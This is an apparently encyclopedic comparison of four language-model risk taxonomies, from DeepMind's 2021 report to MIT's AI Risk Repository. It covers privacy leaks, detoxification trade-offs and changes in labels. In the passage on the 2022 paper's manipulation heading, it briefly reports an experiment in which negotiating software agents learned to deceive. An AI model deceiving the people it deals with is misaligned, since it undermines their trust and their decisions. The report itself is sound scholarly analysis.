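# Language-model risk taxonomies from DeepMind's 2021 report to the AI Risk Repository

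## Risk taxonomies and the four documents compared

A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of categories for the ways a technology may cause harm. Researchers, companies and public bodies have written dozens of them for artificial intelligence, nearly all since 2020. One family began with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same owner as Google, set out 21 risks in six areas. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) revised the scheme for a conference the next summer. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) reworked it as a framework for testing AI systems and extended it to those that produce images and sound. The fourth document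 comes from outside DeepMind. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database that the research group MIT FutureTech first released in August 2024. They took the 2022 paper as a starting point for the database.

### Language models, hazards and harms

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, or of smaller units such as characters. The usual construction, which Weidinger and colleagues give in an appendix to the 2021 report, breaks a sequence into steps. For three words it reads:

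p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

The last term is the probability of the third word given the first two. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) for each batch of text to make that text more probable. The model outputs probabilities, so to produce text, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A chatbot does the same, starting from the user's message.

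Some well-known problems follow almost directly from this. A model that closely matches its training text will also match the prejudices in that text. A likely sentence can also be false. Weidinger and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are nearly the same string of words.

Safety engineers commonly distinguish between hazards, harms and risks. A hazard is a condition that could do damage, a harm is the damage itself, and a risk is the possibility that a hazard leads to harm. For example, somebody's phone number in the training text is a hazard. The risk is that the model prints the number for a stranger, which researchers observed in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without any malicious prompting. If the stranger then harasses the number's owner, the harassment is the harm. Slattery and colleagues borrow a broad definition of AI risk from the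 Society for Risk Analysis, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" linked to developing or deploying AI. Their definition sets no threshold of likelihood or severity, and their database doesn't record either one.

The four documents use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" more loosely than an engineer would. The 2021 report lists risks under both "Information Hazards" and "Misinformation Harms". In the 2023 framework, the first column of the "taxonomy of harm" is headed "risk area". An entry's description is therefore a safer guide than the noun in its title.

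Whether a hazard turns into a harm often depends on people and institutions as much as on the model, which is the idea behind the word *sociotechnical*. Weidinger and colleagues start the 2023 framework from the observation that AI systems need both humans and machines to work as intended. They take from safety engineering the lesson that inspecting each component separately does not establish that the whole is safe. For example, a test of a chatbot's model can measure how often it gets facts wrong, but whether anyone believes an error depends on who is asking, for what purpose, and how clearly the product labels its output. Any damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as whether there are institutions that check facts. In the 2021 report, the word only named an academic field whose literature the authors had read.

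### Choices behind every taxonomy

A taxonomy is useful because it shows risks that a narrower look would miss. A developer who works only on toxic language may filter the model so heavily that it serves some social groups worse, because filters more often misclassify the speech of marginalised groups. Weidinger and colleagues gave this as a reason for considering all the risks together before trying to fix any one of them.

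*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that taxonomies are invaluable for mapping risks but too broad for judging a single application. False information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user wants help with a short story. The objection seems right, and it applies to all four documents here. They can show an assessor where to look, but the assessor has to study a given product to learn how bad a problem is there.

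Risks can be sorted by cause or by effect, and the six areas of the 2021 report mix the two. "Malicious Uses" groups risks by the intention of the person using the model, "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" by the setting in which the model runs, and "Misinformation Harms" by the model's output. A false news article therefore belongs under "Malicious Uses" if somebody meant to deceive and under "Misinformation Harms" if nobody did. DeepMind's researchers were aware of the difference, since their overview table lists the mechanism and the types of harm separately for each area. Slattery and colleagues found the same split across the published literature and could not combine the two kinds of classification. Categories of cause were too unspecific to be much use alone, while categories of harm did not specify the cause. They therefore built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for hazards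 and harms. The second, which is divided into "domains" and "subdomains", grew out of DeepMind's work.

Another difficulty is that many risks fit more than one category. Disinformation written by AI, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious use. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but when coding the collected risks, they used written rules to assign each one to the single domain that seemed most relevant. This prevents double counting, but it also means that the number of risks in each domain depends partly on their judgement of borderline cases.

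Many taxonomies achieve broad coverage by letting categories overlap, as Slattery and colleagues observed, and others stay short by leaving risks out. DeepMind's 2021 report keeps its list manageable by excluding harms that arise in training a model, risks specific to one application, models that combine text with images, and capabilities its authors thought were several years away. When a category is missing from an early document and present in a later one, the authors may have changed their minds about the danger, or they may only have widened the scope.

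### One word, several risks: the case of privacy

Psychologists have long worried about two errors that misleading labels cause. The jingle fallacy is treating two different things as the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is treating one thing as two because it has two names. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples of both from personality tests. Two scales labelled "orderliness" may measure different habits, one with the item "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". Scales for "grit" and "conscientiousness" can both use the item "I finish whatever I begin".

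Slattery and colleagues carry the idea over to AI with the word "privacy". In one published framework it concerns a model that leaks sensitive information from its training data. In another it means freedom from government surveillance. The word can split even within a single document. In the 2022 paper, privacy problems turn up in three of the six areas:

- a model repeats private data from its training text (Information Hazards);
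- a model correctly infers something private, such as a person's sexual orientation, from what that person has typed (Information Hazards again);
- a state or company uses a model to make mass surveillance cheaper (Malicious Uses);
- a user confides in a chatbot that seems human, and someone exploits what it collects (Human-Computer Interaction Harms).

These risks need different remedies. Differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset, may reduce leaks if developers apply it during training. It does little for the person in the second case, whose data may not have been in the training text, and it does not protect citizens from a government that reads their messages.

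The jangle fallacy is just as easy to find. If a chatbot disclosed a stranger's credit card number, the event would fall under "Information Hazards" in the 2021 report and "privacy infringement" in the 2023 framework. An engineer testing for it might speak only of "memorisation". Someone searching the literature for one of these terms could miss work that uses the other two.

Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, warns that merging categories to remove duplicates can erase distinctions worth keeping. He argues that organisational psychologists have concentrated on duplicate names, which standard statistical tools detect fairly well, and have neglected shared names that hide real differences. The warning also applies to AI risk taxonomies. A taxonomist who merged everything labelled "privacy" would lose the information a developer needs to choose a remedy.

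### The setting in 2020 and 2021

DeepMind's researchers began the first report in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. In 2020 OpenAI had described GPT-3, a model that could take on many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and several laboratories were building larger ones. DeepMind's was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind released the report on risks on the same day as a paper on Gopher and a paper on a more efficient design, and announced all three in *Language modelling at scale*. ChatGPT was still about a year away, and few people outside research groups had used such a model. The available evidence came mostly from laboratory tests and from older language technologies such as voice assistants.

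Weidinger and colleagues gave *responsible innovation*, an idea from the study of science policy, as their reason for writing. Their 2022 paper, which describes the idea more fully, asks innovators to anticipate, reflect on and evaluate a technology's benefits and risks, to bring in the views of other communities, and to act on what they learn. The 2021 report does only part of this, since it does not weigh benefits and describes deeper work with outside partners and communities as still to come.

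The DeepMind researchers also had earlier work to build on. In March 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues) warned that ever larger training datasets create a "documentation debt" and urged developers to budget for curating and documenting their data. The DeepMind researchers cite it on the environmental impact of training and borrow its example of exclusionary language, the phrase "women doctors", which implies that a doctor is normally a man. In February 2021, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had reported on the abilities and social impact of large models. The 2022 paper draws on their report in cautioning that nobody can list every misuse in advance and in questioning whether machines would undercut people hired to write disinformation. In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani and many co-authors published a long survey of what they called "foundation models", general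 models on which others build many products. Zac Kenton, one of the DeepMind researchers, had written with other colleagues about "language agents", systems that can act only by producing text, and the 2021 report cites that work on manipulation and longer-term risks.

So most of the individual concerns were already in print. Weidinger and colleagues said that several of their risks were neither new nor exclusive to language models. They contributed a way of arranging the risks, and readers can follow the later history of that arrangement through the documents below.

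| Document | Date | Institution | Purpose | Method | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 report | December 2021 | DeepMind | Help laboratories act on risks early | Expert foresight, reading across disciplines | 6 areas, 21 risks |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 paper | June 2022 | DeepMind | Give researchers and the public a shared map | Workshops among DeepMind researchers, literature review | 6 areas; 21 risks by the authors' count, 20 by the headings |
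| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 framework | October 2023 | Google DeepMind | Provide a basis for surveying safety tests | Merging of earlier taxonomies, survey of evaluations | 6 harm areas, 21 entries |
| Slattery and colleagues, the Repository | August 2024, updated since | MIT FutureTech with the University of Queensland and others | Offer a common reference for AI risks of all kinds | Systematic review, coding against an existing taxonomy | 7 domains, 24 subdomains |

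### How to tell whether one taxonomy descends from another

The clearest evidence that one taxonomy drew on another is a stated source. Slattery and colleagues state that they began with the six areas of the 2022 paper and changed them wherever the collected risks did not fit. They also consulted definitions from closely related taxonomies during the first round of coding, so the Repository draws on more than one taxonomy even within the DeepMind family. The 2023 paper presents its framework as a synthesis of several earlier taxonomies, including the 2021 report.

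A taxonomy may not name the earlier one it is most closely related to. The introduction to the 2022 paper describes workshops and a literature review, names no earlier taxonomy as its source, and states that no comprehensive one yet existed. But the 2021 report and the 2022 paper contain, word for word, the same sentence about people disclosing more private information to a "human-like" chatbot than to a "machine-like" one, and two teams are very unlikely to have written it independently. Matching quotations are much weaker evidence of a connection, because both documents may quote the same third party.

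Shared structure is harder to judge, because two taxonomies can resemble each other through a common subject or reading list without either having come from the other. It is stronger evidence that one drew on another where the choice was arbitrary. For example, all four documents put carbon emissions and job quality under one heading, though nothing in the subject requires it. A shared area for misinformation is weak evidence, since anyone who thought about chatbots in 2021 was likely to list false statements, prejudice and leaked data, and many of those who did had read Bender and Bommasani first.

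The 2021 report and the 2023 framework each have six areas and 21 entries. The six areas have a common history, but the matching number of entries appears to be a coincidence. The later list has an entry for defamation, which the earlier one lacks, and another for the exploitation of workers who label training data, which was outside the scope of the 2021 report.

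## The 2021 report: risks gathered by expert foresight

Weidinger and colleagues spent most of a year collecting ways a language model might do harm. They read research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, reports from civil society groups, and news stories, and added risks from their own experience. This was not a systematic review with fixed search terms and rules about what to include, so another team could not repeat it to check whether they would find the same 21 risks.

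Most entries open with a short exchange, often invented, between a user and a model. In one, a user with a sudden headache, nausea and double vision asks whether this is dangerous, and the model blames a hangover, although the symptoms are those of an aneurysm. The entries then describe the problem, give any examples found and raise complications. Where the report found little research on a risk in language models, it extrapolated from related technologies such as recommender systems and even factory robots. The evidence is therefore uneven, and in an appendix that matches the risks with published studies, the row for inequality and job quality is empty.

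### The six areas and their 21 risks

For each area, the report names the mechanism by which its risks arise and labels each risk as observed or anticipated.

| Risk area | Mechanism | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | The model accurately reproduces unjust or toxic speech from its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
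| Information Hazards | The model outputs private or dangerous information that its training text contains or implies | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation Harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading or poor information | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
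| Malicious Uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | A system built on the model converses directly with a user | Stereotypes spread by giving an assistant a gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance on a system that seems human; exploiting users' trust, for example to obtain private information |
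| Automation, Access and Environmental Harms | Widely used products built on the model benefit some groups more than others | Environmental damage from running models; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

The risks in the first area arise when a model accurately reproduces harmful patterns in its training text. In one study the report cites, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Some stereotypes appear only across many outputs, as when a model writes fantasy stories whose villains are always men. The report also distinguishes exclusion from poor performance. A model that defines a family as a married man and woman with children excludes single parents, even if it otherwise works well for them. A model that can answer a question about dolphins in English but not in Czech performs worse for Czech speakers. Poor performance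 often results from a lack of training data, which in turn often results from a lack of commercial interest. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet the report identified no systematic effort to build labelled training data for it.

Information Hazards and Misinformation Harms differ in whether the output is true. True output may do harm if, for example, a chatbot correctly tells someone that they have a grave illness when no doctor is there to help. Removing every falsehood from the training text would not be enough to prevent false output. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat". Weidinger and colleagues add that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to rely on the more accurate one.

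The fourth area covers harm that people intend, and much of it concerns how models could make that harm cheaper to cause. Sending scam emails in bulk was already cheap in 2021, but having a person answer the victims who replied was expensive. A model that could handle the first few exchanges would let a criminal pick out gullible victims automatically.

In the fifth area, the report describes two opposite ways the same risk can arise. People respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it is not human, and may trust it too much. They may also confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and they do not fear its judgement. Making the system seem less human is an obvious remedy for the first problem but might not help with the second.

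The harms in the sixth area have the least in common. Its stated mechanism, that products benefit some groups more than others, explains unequal access well enough but not carbon emissions, which arise whoever benefits. The report describes widespread unemployment as fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. It raises more concern about a labour market with a few well-paid research jobs and many badly paid jobs checking a model's output. It also warns that models could produce text or melodies different enough from an original to escape copyright law but similar enough to replace it in the market.

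### Observed and anticipated risks

The report labels eleven of its 21 risks "observed" and the other ten "anticipated". Weidinger and colleagues use "observed" for well-documented problems that need a remedy and tests of what is acceptable, and "anticipated" for risks that need further analysis to establish how likely they are and when they would be a significant concern. The labels describe the state of the evidence in 2021, not severity, so an anticipated risk could be worse than an observed one.

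The report applies the labels "observed" and "anticipated" unevenly. It classes disinformation as anticipated, although a student had already used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a technology forum, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. It classes material harm from bad advice as observed, but its example is a test in which a GPT-3 chatbot told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. It also classes leading users to unethical acts as observed, but its evidence is that GPT-3 predicted human moral judgements poorly, and it cites no user who acted on GPT-3's advice. The evidence that assistants with female names and voices spread stereotypes comes largely from voice assistants, most of which did not run on language models at the time.

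The labels seem to describe what the technology does more than how it harms people. To find out whether anyone had been hurt, a reader has to look at the examples under each heading.

### Where a risk begins and where to treat it

The authors trace the risks to six points of origin:

- the choice of training data;
- the model's robustness, which here includes how well it resists revealing what it has stored;
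- the training method, which favours likely text over true text;
- the computing power that the model needs;
- the intentions of the people who use it;
- who can build, reach and afford the products based on it.

The 2021 report aims to show which risks have a common cause and might therefore have a common remedy. Its most fully developed example is the leaking of private data.

A person's address may enter the training text because a company loses its records or an acquaintance posts it online. The model may memorise the passage during training and later repeat it in response to a stranger's prompt. One team estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples it drew from GPT-2 were word-for-word copies of training text, and some contained personal details. Larger models memorise more. A real-world example in the report is Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, which gave out names, addresses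 and bank account numbers from its training data. ScatterLab had also uploaded a trained model containing personal information to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The company faced a class action and was later fined for collecting users' data without consent.

Weidinger and colleagues say that developers should, in principle, delete private details from the data before training, since the problem starts there. But the text comes from an enormous number of web pages, and they cite doubts that anyone can clean it thoroughly. People may also withdraw their consent later, and deleting a record from the dataset does not remove it from a model that has already learned it.

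A developer can also change the training procedure, using differential privacy. In its basic form this is a guarantee about any two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where M is the training procedure and ε is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is small, the result is almost as likely with the record as without it, so the finished model can reveal little about that record. The protection weakens if the same phone number appears in many records. It was also largely untried at scale: by late 2021, published examples of private training from scratch had reached a model of 340 million parameters, and Gopher was about 800 times larger.

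A third remedy, applied after training, is to restrict who uses the model, or to keep it on the company's own servers and block certain outputs. The address stays in the model, but a stranger has fewer chances to extract it. ScatterLab instead made its model public on GitHub.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warns that where a risk originates is not a direct guide to the remedy. Several remedies usually exist, and one further downstream may be more practical. One reason is that laboratories trained large models infrequently because of the expense, so they took a long time to correct an error in the training data but could change an output filter quickly. However, a filter leaves the underlying problem in place, and if it fails, people may face that problem until the next model.

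The point-of-origin argument is therefore more useful for ruling out remedies than for choosing between them. For example, deleting someone's data cannot stop a model from guessing their religion from what they type. But a developer who knows that private data leaks from the training text still has to decide whether to clean the text, change the training or restrict access, based on what each costs and how well it works.

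Weidinger and colleagues also discuss who can act on these risks. A product designer can stop presenting an assistant as a submissive woman, but misinformation also needs action from policymakers and civil society. They still place much of the responsibility on the laboratories that train the models, because few outsiders could examine a raw model in 2021 and research was turning into products too quickly for others to catch every problem.

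### Remedies that make another risk worse

The report's example of a toxicity filter that serves some social groups worse rests mainly on two studies.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a standard model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained others on the same text after removing documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They gave each model a set of inoffensive prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. For 44% of the prompts, the classifier scored at least one of the standard model's continuations as toxic. The strictest filter reduced this to 17%, and adding a second filter on the output reduced it to 1%.

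The filtered models were worse at covering text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong filtering. A developer who kept trying to lower the score could easily have removed harmless text.

The second study, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured the loss on tweets by *perplexity*, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the words of a text. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in what Xu and colleagues call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English than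 on White-aligned English. Another method, at a very strong setting, increased that gap to almost 400 times. Crowdworkers also found that the quality of the models' writing fell further when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who do not know African-American English sometimes mark it as offensive. Much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words for those groups often appear in toxic comments, and the classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. If they are right, the conflict between less toxicity and equal performance comes partly from poor labels, and better labels should ease it. They propose better annotation but note that it may cost more.

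Better labels would not remove the whole difference, though. DeepMind tested Gopher and its smaller versions without such detoxification and found higher perplexity on African-American English at every size. Larger models did better on both dialects, but the gap did not close.

Weidinger and colleagues describe other similar conflicts. Checking whether a model treats minorities fairly may mean collecting more personal data about them. A chatbot that avoids hate speech by refusing to discuss the Holocaust withholds historical knowledge. More efficient training may encourage laboratories to build larger models and use as much energy as before. They also hoped that some remedies would reduce several risks together, such as careful filtering of training data, which is close to the method that went wrong in the toxicity studies. Whether a filter helps or harms seems to depend on how well it tells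 harmful text from harmless text.

### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues excluded harms that occur while a company builds a model, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and concentrated on the model in operation. Their argument for this is strongest for energy use. Amazon's cloud business attributed 90% of demand for machine learning to running models rather than training them, and the chipmaker Nvidia put it at 80–90%. But both companies sell computing equipment or services, and Weidinger and colleagues say that robust data is lacking. The argument doesn't justify excluding harms to the labellers, whose work is finished before the model goes into use. The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds, since many of the risks they include begin with choices about training data.

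The 2021 report also excludes risks that depend on a specific application. A general model has no defined users when it leaves the laboratory, so it is hard to say whom it will affect. That is a fair reason, but the report does not apply the exclusion strictly, since its entire fifth area concerns one broad application, the chatbot, and includes examples of people who turn to one for psychotherapy.

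The report excludes models that combine language with images or robotics, arguing that they need their own assessment. It gives some support for this: language can reveal a person's class or education in ways that a photograph may not, so a remedy designed for face recognition will not necessarily suit a language model. But criminals can combine media. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) includes a fraud, taken from a database of AI incidents, that used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The 2021 list has an entry for fraud, but its discussion of impersonation is about writing style.

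The last two exclusions are risks that depend on capabilities the authors thought were several years away, and risks that depend on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The authors left both to the separate literature on AI safety. This kept the list close to evidence that a laboratory could act on at the time. However, the cut-off required forecasting future capabilities, and the authors did not find it easy to draw. They still included models that might one day infer a military strategy from scattered documents, and coding tools that might write malware with less and less human help.

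### What expert foresight can establish

Foresight of this kind can identify harms before they happen and explain how they would come about. The argument about Leila's cat and the worry about a model that is right 99% of the time required only an understanding of how the model works, and waiting for incidents would have been a poor way to discover either problem.

The report's list of risks cannot show how often each harm occurs. The number of risks in an area depends on how finely the report divides it, so listing four risks for malicious use and three for misinformation doesn't show which is more common. Rao and colleagues later compared 967 risks that researchers had foreseen, taken from the AI Risk Repository, with 869 recorded incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the foreseen risks but only 4% of the incidents. Malicious use made up a larger share of the incidents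 (22%) than of the foreseen risks (17%), as did misinformation (13% and 6%). The incidents come from news reports, which tend to miss slow harms such as rising inequality, so their shares are not true frequencies either.

Weidinger and colleagues also did not rate the severity of their risks. Expert ratings have their own problems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists judged 24 categories of risk. They had no proven record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% came from Europe or North America. The study also notes that people may find it easier to picture a severe security failure than a severe but gradual social change.

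These doubts apply with more force to a list drawn up inside one company. A laboratory's staff have an obvious conflict of interest when they decide which of its risks are in scope, although Weidinger and colleagues assign responsibility to laboratories, which suggests that they were not trying to protect their employer. The lack of outside knowledge is probably the more serious weakness. They write that the people best able to recognise a harmful stereotype are often those it affects, and that some local stereotypes may come to light only through fieldwork. By that standard, researchers reading the literature were bound to miss some.

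Expert foresight also cannot show that the list is complete. When Slattery and colleagues later tried to sort published risks into the six areas, as revised in 2022, the risks that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security, and failures of governance such as reckless competition. Evidence from developers suggests that the report's exclusion of superintelligence does not explain the first group. Rao and colleagues collected the risks that developers describe in "model cards", the documentation published alongside a model. When they sorted these into DeepMind's categories, more than 62% went into the area for discrimination and toxicity, partly because some had no better category. The Repository does have a category for system failures, and 37% of the same risks fell into it. Nearly all of those were ordinary shortcomings, such as bugs and unreliable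 output, and less than 1% of the developers' risks concerned an AI pursuing its own goals. None of the report's five exclusions covers ordinary malfunction. Weidinger and colleagues come closest to explaining the omission in a footnote, where they set aside nonsensical output because it is unlikely to make anyone believe something false.

DeepMind's 2021 report describes itself as a snapshot, and keeping such a list up to date takes a lot of work. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods for firms that aim to build artificial general intelligence, names the time required as the main drawback of taxonomies and points out that DeepMind's 2022 version had 23 authors. It advises those firms not to rely on a single taxonomy.

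## The 2022 conference paper: what a close comparison shows

Weidinger and colleagues published the revised taxonomy in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference in Seoul on fairness and accountability in computing. Both versions have the same 23 authors, listed in a different order. They cut the report from more than 60 pages to 16 but kept all six risk areas, and they didn't move any risk from one area to another.

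Most of the changes are editorial. The main exceptions are that the 2022 paper gives "observed" and "anticipated" new meanings, puts manipulation under a separate heading, no longer names help with building weapons as a risk, and drops the analysis of where each risk begins.

### The two lists side by side

The 2021 report often titles a risk differently in its overview table and its section heading. For example, "Lower performance by social group" in the overview is "Lower performance for some languages and social groups" in the section heading. Comparing the overview with the 2022 headings would make several risks look renamed when they weren't, so the table below compares section headings, slightly shortened. "Moved" means that a risk's position within its area changed.

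| Area | 2021 report | 2022 paper | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Same | Kept | Observed |
| I | Exclusionary norms | Same | Kept; moved from second to third | Observed |
| I | Toxic language | Hate speech and offensive language | Renamed; moved from third to second | Observed |
| I | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Same | Kept | Observed |
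| II | Leaking private information | Leaking sensitive information | Renamed; takes in part of another risk | Observed |
| II | Correctly inferring private information | Correctly inferring sensitive information | Renamed; takes in part of another risk | Anticipated |
| II | Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information | No heading | Merged into the two risks above | Anticipated in 2021 |
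| III | False or misleading information | Same | Kept | Observed |
| III | Material harm from false or poor information | Same | Kept; takes in another risk | Observed |
| III | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | No heading | Merged into material harm | Observed in 2021 |
| IV | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Same | Kept | Anticipated, then observed |
| IV | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Same | Kept; moved from second to third | Anticipated |
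| IV | Code for cyber attacks, weapons or malicious use | Code for cyber security threats | Renamed and narrowed; moved from third to second | Anticipated |
| IV | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Same | Kept | Anticipated |
| V | Overreliance on human-like systems, or unsafe use | Same | Kept; moved from first to second | Anticipated |
| V | Exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation | Exploiting trust to reach private information; nudging, deception or manipulation | Split in two | Anticipated |
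| V | Stereotypes through implied gender or ethnic identity | Same | Kept; moved from third to first | Observed |
| VI | Environmental harms from operating models | Same | Kept | Observed |
| VI | Inequality and job quality | Same | Kept | Anticipated |
| VI | Undermining creative economies | Same | Kept | Anticipated |
| VI | Unequal access to benefits | Same | Kept | Observed, then anticipated |

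Fourteen of the 21 risks keep their headings, four have new ones, two no longer have a heading, and one has been split into two. The changes of order matter little, because the authors never present the order as a ranking. In 2022 the observed risks come first in each area, which explains why stereotypes moved to the top of the fifth area. That does not explain why hate speech now precedes exclusionary norms.

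### Renamed areas and risks

The first area changed from "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" to "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion". The toxic-language risk within it is hardly narrower, although "hate speech" is a narrower term than "toxicity". The risk's heading adds "offensive language", and its description still covers profanity, insults and threats but omits sexually explicit content, which the 2021 definition included.

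The sixth area's title changed from "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" to "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms", and its description changed more. The 2021 report gave unequal benefits as the mechanism of harm, which did not explain carbon emissions. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues added that the products harm some groups more than others, which fits environmental damage better.

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" also enlarges the environmental entry, which now distinguishes the energy a model uses, the emissions of products built on it, the effects of those products on people's behaviour, and the metals and other materials in the hardware. The paper predicts that the products and the changes in behaviour will matter more for total emissions than the model's own energy use, and will be harder to measure. Yet most of its evidence on energy concerns training, which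 the paper excludes. Training Gopher, for example, produced emissions equivalent to 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, comparable to about 300 passengers' return trips between London and New York.

The new heading for malicious code reflects a change in content. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues warned that coding tools might help people write software for autonomous weapons. The 2022 entry discusses only malware and false reports of security flaws, and the overview table has just a phrase about the "weaponisation" of code. The later version has no entry for help with building weapons.

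### Two mergers and a split

The 2021 report had a separate entry for true information that is dangerous for reasons other than personal privacy, such as a trade secret or an unfixed software vulnerability. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues replaced "private" with "sensitive" in the two neighbouring headings and divided this entry between them. Under leaks, they added the example of Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, which had revealed working API keys, the codes that programs use to access online services.

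Merging the leaks makes sense, because a trade secret and a home address can escape from training text in the same way. But the 2022 paper also lists under leaks the idea that a future model might work out a military strategy from scattered data. That would be an inference, so it doesn't fit the heading, and nobody had observed it, so it doesn't fit the label either. The 2021 entry considered a truthful answer about suicide methods, given to a user who needed a helpline, and warned that blocking sensitive information might amount to a new form of censorship. The 2022 paper dropped both points in the merger.

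The risk that a model leads users to unethical or illegal acts became part of the entry on material harm. One sentence about it survives almost word for word, as does the evidence that models judge ethical questions poorly. The two entries already overlapped in 2021, when both covered users who break the law on a model's advice, so the merger removed some duplication. It also blurred a distinction, because the combined heading is about harm from false or poor information, and a chatbot can encourage cruelty without stating anything false. The model in the 2021 example did both when it cited invented research to recommend "physical escalation" to someone who kept fighting with his wife.

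The 2021 report had two titles for its risk about users' trust. The one in the overview table mentioned only the extraction of private information, while the section heading mentioned nudging and manipulation. The 2022 paper puts privacy and manipulation under separate headings. Nearly all the material under the manipulation heading comes from the 2021 report, including an experiment in which two software agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The split is still worthwhile because a company that stopped storing its users' conversations would reduce the danger to their privacy, but its chatbot could still manipulate them.

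### Twenty-one risks or twenty

The abstract and the introduction of the 2022 paper both give a total of 21 risks. The headings give 20. Ten observed risks have numbered sections: four in the first area, two under misinformation and one in each of the other four areas. Ten anticipated risks have unnumbered headings: one under Information Hazards and three in each of the last three areas. Starting from the 2021 list, the calculation is:

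21 − 2 (merged into other risks) + 1 (from the split) = 20

Slattery and colleagues, who reproduced the 2022 taxonomy before adapting it for the Repository, also list 20 risks, with the same ten labels of each kind. Their wording follows the paper's headings, so their list confirms the number of headings but is not evidence of which risks the paper was meant to include. The overview table does not show this either, because it lists types of harm for each area, whereas the 2021 table listed every risk. The abstract of Weidinger and colleagues' paper in PhilSci-Archive, where a co-author deposited it in December 2022, still gives the number of risks as 21.

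The 2022 paper gives a total of 21 risks but has headings for only 20, and nothing in it identifies a twenty-first. The number a writer attributes to the paper therefore depends on whether they repeat its total or count its headings.

### Relabelled risks

Only two risks changed label outright. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to benefits went from observed to anticipated. The mergers and the split account for the rest of the difference in the totals:

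- Observed: 11 − 1 (unethical acts) + 1 (disinformation) − 1 (unequal access) = 10
- Anticipated: 10 − 1 (sensitive information) + 1 (from the split) − 1 (disinformation) + 1 (unequal access) = 10

These totals leave out one partial change. The 2021 report classed the leaking of secrets other than personal data as an anticipated risk. The 2022 paper includes it in an observed risk, and the Copilot example supports the new label.

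The labels also changed meaning. In 2021, "anticipated" left open how likely a risk was. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same risks. They use "anticipated" for risks they already consider likely enough to deserve attention, and they expect more of these to be observed over time. "Observed" now means that there is evidence of the risk in language models, and a laboratory test can supply that evidence.

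The change for disinformation is easy to defend under the new definition. The evidence includes the student's blog post written with GPT-3 and a study in which people could not tell a model's fake news from human writing. But the 2021 report already cited both, and it also contained every source listed under "Evidence" in the 2022 entry. The overview table adds one newer paper, by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, on making language models produce propaganda. The relabelling therefore seems to reflect a different reading of known evidence more than a new discovery. It does not show that disinformation campaigns had started using language models.

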